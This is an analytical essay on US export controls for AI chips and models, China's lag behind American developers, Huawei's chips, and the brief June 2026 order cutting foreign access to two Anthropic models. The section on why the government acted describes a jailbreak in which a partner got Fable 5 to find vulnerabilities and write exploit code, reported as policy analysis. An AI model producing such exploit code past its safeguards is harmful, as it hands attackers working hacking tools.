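DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the best closed models, and attributed this to a smaller training run. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips.

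Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a different problem at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said American developers could devote huge amounts of computing to research on next-generation models, while his team used most of its computing to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

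Executives may blame chips to excuse weak results, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, because the Chinese government likes to hear about self-reliance. Outside estimates also support their claims. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI had used more than that for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier, and xAI used about 33 times as much for Grok 4. Epoch AI marks the Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 figures as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close the gap between them.

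### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, from the release of an American model until a Chinese one matches it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many standard tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

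The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the tests itself. CAISI (2026) treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800 on CAISI's published scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by about eight months.

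DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, mostly because it chose different tests. On public mathematics contests, V4 Pro solved 96% to 97% of the problems, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private test is better evidence. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

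In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On PortBench, however, it scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 80%. The gap is therefore wider if the comparison includes models that American developers have not released to everyone.

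On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimated that it had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that companies may prefer a model near the frontier that costs 40% less and that they can run themselves.

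Others were less impressed by Kimi K3. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, found that the model performed well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

| Who measured | Chinese models | Lag |
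|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |

The capability gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly grown since 2023, although American companies' lead in computing power has. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with better methods and some by distilling stronger American models.

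US chip controls did not restrict French or German companies, which makes Europe a useful comparison. In May 2025 Mistral, the leading French developer, released a model that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 139.4 for Alibaba's best open model of the previous month and 146.8 for OpenAI's o3. China did better with restricted chips than Europe did with unrestricted access, so chips cannot be the only thing that decides who gets near the frontier.

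### Huawei's output

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later put the figure at about 800,000. The estimates may differ partly because of what they count as Huawei's own production. CSIS found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei, which could keep turning them into finished chips for some time.

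Huawei's chips have improved unevenly. The Ascend 950DT, its newest in late 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half the H100's and less than a quarter of the B200's. It is slower than Huawei's 910C from the year before. But it has 144 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and can read it faster. Answering users' questions depends heavily on memory, so the chip is better suited to that than to training.

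Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei would make more chips each year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

Much of this weakness comes from controls on chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory, which keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips in quantity. Controls on finished chips help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the Chinese market. A government could keep the controls on machines and memory while relaxing those on finished chips, as Washington partly did when it agreed to consider sales of the H200.

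### DeepSeek moves its users to Huawei chips

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many people it could serve with the Pro version. DeepSeek expected to cut its price sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year.

By December DeepSeek was serving some of its users on Huawei chips. In October it had published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that the software worked with both companies' chips. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) identifies this as the code behind DeepSeek's live V4.1 Flash service.

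Lian Run (2026), in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, gives DeepSeek's figures for live traffic on the 950DT chip, using Flash, the lighter line of its models. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and text then appeared at 138 tokens a second. Each chip brought in 118 yuan (about US$17) of revenue an hour at off-peak prices, before costs.

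Software has been one of Huawei's biggest problems. Programmers have spent years adapting their work to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, describes how long Huawei's customers needed to adapt models to its chips. DeepSeek has now open-sourced inference code for those chips, so any company can copy its solutions. Shares in several firms linked to Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit the next day.

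Phoenix's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) argues that Chinese model developers, once only buyers of chips, are now helping to build the domestic chip industry. It also recounts a story from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to ask for technical advice and its engineers suggested improvements to Nvidia's designs. If the story is true, Huawei now has the help of engineers who might otherwise have kept helping Nvidia.

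Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware, but image models are much smaller than frontier language models. No developer has yet shown that it can train a model like Kimi K3 on Chinese chips alone.

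### Renting abroad, and what happens without it

Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia chips for training and rent many of them in South-East Asia, so the November 2026 rule on rented computing is the hardest test so far.

In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with two of the companies described the likely effects. According to the report, Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

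A longer interval between releases would widen a company's average gap to the frontier, even if each new model were just as close to the frontier on release day. Suppose a company's models are four months behind when they are released. The company would be seven months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and ten months behind if it released one every 12 months.

These are forecasts by unnamed people, and Chinese companies that want the rule relaxed would gain by exaggerating the harm. One of the sources also said that better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic were partly responsible for Z.ai's delay. Those safeguards were private companies' decisions and would have slowed Z.ai even without export controls. A slowdown in Chinese releases in 2027 will therefore be hard to attribute to the chip rule alone.

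The market for rented chips reacted quickly. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell from US$7.72 at the end of October to US$7.19 on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Asian data-centre operators began asking American companies whether they wanted the space. If enough of them do, the buildings and chips will stay in South-East Asia, and the rule will have changed who trains models there.

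### The Megaspeed affair

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The department will probably refuse most applications, according to the Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department also listed six linked companies, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions.

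Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into whether it had diverted chips to China, and Singapore began its own in February 2025. In June 2025 officials from both countries inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) also reports that Apex had paid Megaspeed and others about US$4.2 billion in advance to rent computing in South-East Asia, and received claims on some of their assets in return. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, pledged its whole business.

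The case became a political scandal in November, after reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the spying accusation groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not yet listed Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and returned two weeks later, on the day the department listed the company.

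No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. It says its business is lawful, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and says Apex never diverted controlled chips. A source told Reuters that large advance payments are common between data centres and their customers.

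Much of the computing at issue may have been legal at the time, but the case shows how slowly the United States enforced its controls. More than two years passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, and the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the department was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Singapore says the US gave it only limited help with its own investigation. In practice, Chinese companies faced looser controls than the published rules set out.

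### What the controls cost American suppliers

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and their co-authors, a group that includes economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of business relationships to find American firms that were supplying Chinese companies when the US placed those companies under export controls. They compared these suppliers with similar firms that had no such customers.

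In the 20 days after an export-control announcement, an affected supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict. The average company lost US$857 million in market value, and the total loss was about US$130 billion. The suppliers later had lower profits, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, perhaps fearing that the controls would be extended to them. They did not replace the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries.

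The study covers controls on named Chinese companies in many industries, so it doesn't measure the cost of the AI chip thresholds. Nvidia's accounts are more useful for that. After the H20 restriction in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off US$4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. The loss was large, but revenue that quarter was US$44 billion, and demand from American technology companies more than made up for the missing Chinese sales. Lost income from China has not yet left Nvidia short of money for research. A supplier without such strong demand elsewhere would be hurt more, as Crosignani and colleagues found.

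### China's limits on leaving

Beijing also tries to keep AI companies and staff from moving abroad. Many Chinese firms have opened offices in Singapore to reduce their exposure to the conflict with Washington, a practice sometimes called "Singapore-washing", according to AsiaOne. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported US$2 billion or more.

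China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale of Manus complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the company's founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase after a security review and told the parties to cancel it. Beijing treated Manus as Chinese because its founders had developed the technology in China, although its head office and its buyer were abroad.

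Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Claude, and did not train frontier models itself. But the decision was a warning to founders that moving the head office would not free a company from Chinese control. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, and The Information had reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely.

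These limits make it harder to isolate the effect of the chip restrictions. Part of China's strength in AI may come from people and companies that would otherwise have left, which would make the restrictions look less effective than they were. Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases has the opposite effect, because it caused some of the chip shortage since 2025.

### Slower, or separate?

One reading of this record is that the controls slowed China and helped keep the frontier in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap models alarmed American investors. He wrote that costs fall every year for everyone, so a cheap model from China did not show that the controls had failed. He expected the best models to need millions of chips soon, and the controls to determine whether China could get them. Developers with fewer chips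 can do fewer large training runs and, as Lin complained, fewer experiments. On this view, Chinese companies would have caught up by now if they could have bought whatever chips they wanted.

Jensen Huang takes the opposite view and called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argues that they gave Chinese chipmakers the customers, public money and determination to replace Nvidia. DW reports a similar effect on models, as Chinese companies responded to the chip curbs by building open models on "good enough" technology. A shortage of computing power also rewards efficient engineering. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. On this view, the US has lost a customer, gained a competitor and lost its influence over Chinese AI. Both men have a financial interest in their arguments, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese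 developers and Huang's wants to sell to them.

| Observation | Controls slowed China | Controls sped up a separate industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models trail by a few months | Fits | Fits |
| DeepSeek serves users on Huawei chips | Fits, as a substitute for better chips | Fits |
| Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips to train abroad | Fits | Counts against it |
| Huawei's output grows more slowly than Nvidia's | Fits | Counts against it |
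| Beijing discourages purchases of chips Washington allows | Counts against it | Fits |

People most often cite the steady seven-month lag, but it can't show whether the controls had an effect, because nobody knows whether the gap without them would have been zero months or the same seven. The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence. They paid to train on foreign hardware despite the legal risk, which implies that Chinese chips were not an adequate substitute for foreign ones in training in 2025 and 2026.

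The case for a separate industry is stronger for running models than for training them. DeepSeek's published code makes it easier for other companies to move to Huawei chips, and those that switch may not return to Nvidia if Washington relaxes its rules. China's push for its own chips predates the 2022 controls. It set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Phoenix traces the drive for technological self-sufficiency to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training that year.

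Both readings can be right if they concern different periods. The controls may hold back Chinese training for several years while Huawei improves, but leave the United States with less influence afterwards. The effects of the rented-chip rule should show how long that improvement takes. If Moonshot's releases slow down as its sources expect, that will mean Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. If a Chinese developer trains a model near the frontier on Ascend chips in 2027, Huang's argument will look much stronger than it does now.

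## The June 2026 order on foreign access to two American models

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can use to build models. In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to bar foreigners from using two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

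Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a user in Berlin, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

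Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Few American cloud companies could have separated their users that quickly either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had told providers in an opinion on cloud computing that they didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, and most had little other reason to record it.

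Anthropic's technical staff met US officials almost every day after the letter arrived, including at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

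Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase from the second letter that Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes without explaining. No law requires an American developer to get approval before releasing a model, but Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

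### Why the government acted

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy of Lutnick's letter that his stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave no evidence in the letter.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later gave. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could jailbreak Fable 5 (get past its safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the export order was a last resort.

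There is a good security argument for cutting off access before finishing an investigation. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic had held an earlier Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking ability. Anyone who got past the safeguards would therefore have had, at least for some tasks, a model that its developer considered too dangerous for the public. An intelligence service could do this quietly, and the software flaws it found in a few days would still be useful after it lost access. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the order's legal basis, accepts that the public record gave the government some factual grounds for fearing foreign military intelligence.

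In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the evidence was too thin to justify such a drastic step. The company said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across many tasks. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

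Anthropic later gave a less reassuring account. According to Enterprise AI World, the company said that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The safeguards had therefore failed to stop something they were supposed to prevent. It is still unclear whether the failure helped attackers much. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, a spy shut out of Fable 5 would have lost very little.

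More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, arguing that it took the best tools from defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Other critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. Earlier in the year, the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if hacking ability was the only concern.

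Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Members asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler answered (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that CAISI does such assessments for the Commerce Department. He didn't describe the findings.

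### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. With an "is informed" letter, it instead privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, effective immediately. The government used the same method in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China.

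Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Canada and Germany are not on the list, yet the order applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which this power covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could reply that a Chinese agent can open an account from anywhere.

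The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls while the government works out permanent ones. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The order did not rest on ECCN 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's category for model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a close reading of the published letter, considers that basis unlikely because BIS had rescinded the rule. The category was technically still in the regulations in June, but BIS was not enforcing it. It also would not have suited the order, because it did not limit hosted access.

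An "is informed" letter is fast and secret, which helps when the danger is urgent, but it skips most of the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that nobody had to consult them about the letter to Anthropic. That answer is convincing for the military-intelligence ground, but the provision on emerging technologies has its own process. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that provision's interagency and public notice steps. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial exemption.

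### Whether an answer to a prompt is an export

The order raised an issue that American law had not settled, which was whether a company exports its model when a foreigner types a prompt and gets an answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner, and releasing "technology" or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats the release as an export to the person's home country. If a French engineer in Boston reads the plans for a controlled machine, the plans have legally been exported to France. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

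A user of Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but doesn't receive the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered similar cases three times. A 2009 opinion held that providing computing capacity is a service, and that the provider isn't sending the customer any product, software or technology. A 2011 opinion told cloud companies that they didn't need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintain their systems. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software is exported when a foreigner runs a program on an American server, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which leaves the government some room to apply export controls.

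Under an exception in the 2009 opinion, a provider can need a licence if it knows its service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons, even though the service itself is not an export. The government can therefore restrict cloud services when it has a specific user and purpose in mind, but the order on Anthropic's models did not name a user or a purpose.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control, and the legal case is different for each.

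| What the government controls | Whom it stops | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mostly Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who would get them | Lutnick's order covered the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS had treated use over the internet as a service outside its rules |

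To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to treat access to a model as a release of the technology inside it. It could argue that access hands over the technology bit by bit if a model's answers can carry its abilities abroad through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models by sending them huge numbers of questions.

Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue that giving a foreigner access to a model releases technology because the model could be distilled, and thinks the argument fails. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Object code is also a close parallel. A skilled engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States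 as a deemed export. The possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make access to it a release either.

The parallel has limits, since the regulations explicitly exempt object code and don't mention access to AI models. The distillation argument's bigger weakness is that it could justify restricting customers who send millions of questions, but hardly banning a student who sends ten. It also has little to do with the danger Lutnick described, because a spy who wants code to attack a power company can get it from one good answer without copying the model.

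The argument that individual answers are exports fits that danger much better. The regulations count information as technology if it is necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and they control some hacking tools. A company that sent a user abroad instructions for building such a tool would therefore be exporting them, and might need a licence. Most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, would not need one. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate the two kinds of answer. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

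Opponents of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That is weak evidence, because legislators also write bills to remove doubts about existing powers. The government's behaviour since June is stronger evidence. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, it wrote the November rule to cover the supply of chips to data centres. It did not claim that renting is an export, which would have been simpler if officials were confident in the June theory.

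### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US sanctions, protects from government control.

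Both arguments faced obstacles. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a customer has to show that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. The protection for informational materials is in the sanctions law, but Lutnick had relied on the export law, which has no equivalent. The export regulations do exempt published software, but Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the model.

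Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or on whether hosted access is an export. Both questions will probably stay open until BIS uses the power again and the order lasts long enough for a court to decide.

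### Europe's reaction and its earlier plans

The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, thought the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order might have been a sensible or a clumsy response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The order's terms support his view, since it treated Europeans no worse than anyone else outside the United States. Washington's intentions may not matter much to a European hospital or bank that lost a service overnight.

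The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) concludes that the shutdown renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI. MeriTalk's (2026) summary of the report mentions no new budget, purchase or data centre. European governments and companies had already made large commitments to such efforts well before June.

| Announced | Commitment | Amount |
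|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Data centres and other AI projects in France, largely with private and foreign money | €109 billion |
| February 2025 | European Commission fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training | €20 billion |
| June 2025 | Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million |
| September 2025 | Investment in Mistral, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML | €1.7 billion |
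| November 2025 | Data centre of the German retailer Schwarz Group at Lübbenau | €11 billion |
| February 2026 | Mistral's data centre in Sweden | €1.2 billion |

These are announcements, and companies may end up spending less. They also make it easy to overestimate the effect of the June order, because the spending was decided earlier. If the Commission picks a gigafactory site in 2027, or Mistral fills its Swedish building with chips, they will be following plans made before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A project would count as a response only if it were new, or larger or earlier than planned. The 46 countries that Kerry counts as having public money in sovereign AI projects had also begun those efforts before the shutdown.

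The planned European sites are also small by American standards. The Commission wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If they were all Nvidia B200s, one site would have the computing power of roughly 230,000 H100s, about a sixth of Colossus 2. Europe would still be buying the chips from an American company subject to American export rules.

### How much an 18-day order can change

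The order changed where people could use two models, but not where anyone trained one. Large data centres take years to plan and build, and nothing built or cancelled during those 18 days could have been a response to the letter.

The effect is also hard to measure by comparing countries, because Anthropic's shutdown affected everyone, including Americans. From 26 to 30 June, some American organisations had Mythos 5 back while European ones did not, but four days is too short for a useful comparison. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so a European company that moved to a Chinese open-weight model that summer might have feared another American order, or simply found a cheaper model that was good enough.

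The possibility of another order may matter more than the order that ended. In his second letter, Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate with the government's new system for reviewing models before release.

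CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that controls this strict push buyers towards alternatives, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them. Suppose a European bank loses €1 million for each day without its AI model and expects one 18-day cutoff every five years. Its expected loss of €3.6 million a year would justify paying a second supplier or keeping an open-weight model ready, but not paying for a frontier training cluster. A thousand such companies would lose €3.6 billion a year between them, so a government that added up the losses might think a national model worth the money, even though each company could protect itself more cheaply.

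The ban on foreign employees could have had a more direct effect on where companies build frontier AI. American developers rely heavily on researchers from other countries, and Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on the weights would make it very hard for these companies to recruit abroad. Moving foreign researchers to a London office would not have helped, because the order applied worldwide. A foreign researcher who wanted to keep working on frontier models without a licence would have had to join a company outside the United States. The ban might also have barred some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 after two weeks, four days before he restored public access.

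## Earlier controls on encryption software, satellites and a recommendation algorithm

The June 2026 order ended too soon to show what a long cutoff would do to the AI industry. Three older controls lasted for years, so researchers know more about who replaced the restricted product and what moved abroad. The United States limited exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and treated commercial satellites as weapons from 1999 to 2014. China has restricted exports of recommendation algorithms like TikTok's since 2020.

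### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption as a munition and generally let companies export commercial products only with 40-bit keys, because officials wanted to keep reading the messages of criminals and foreign governments. The US standard at the time used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

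Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up 10% or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost business beyond encryption too.

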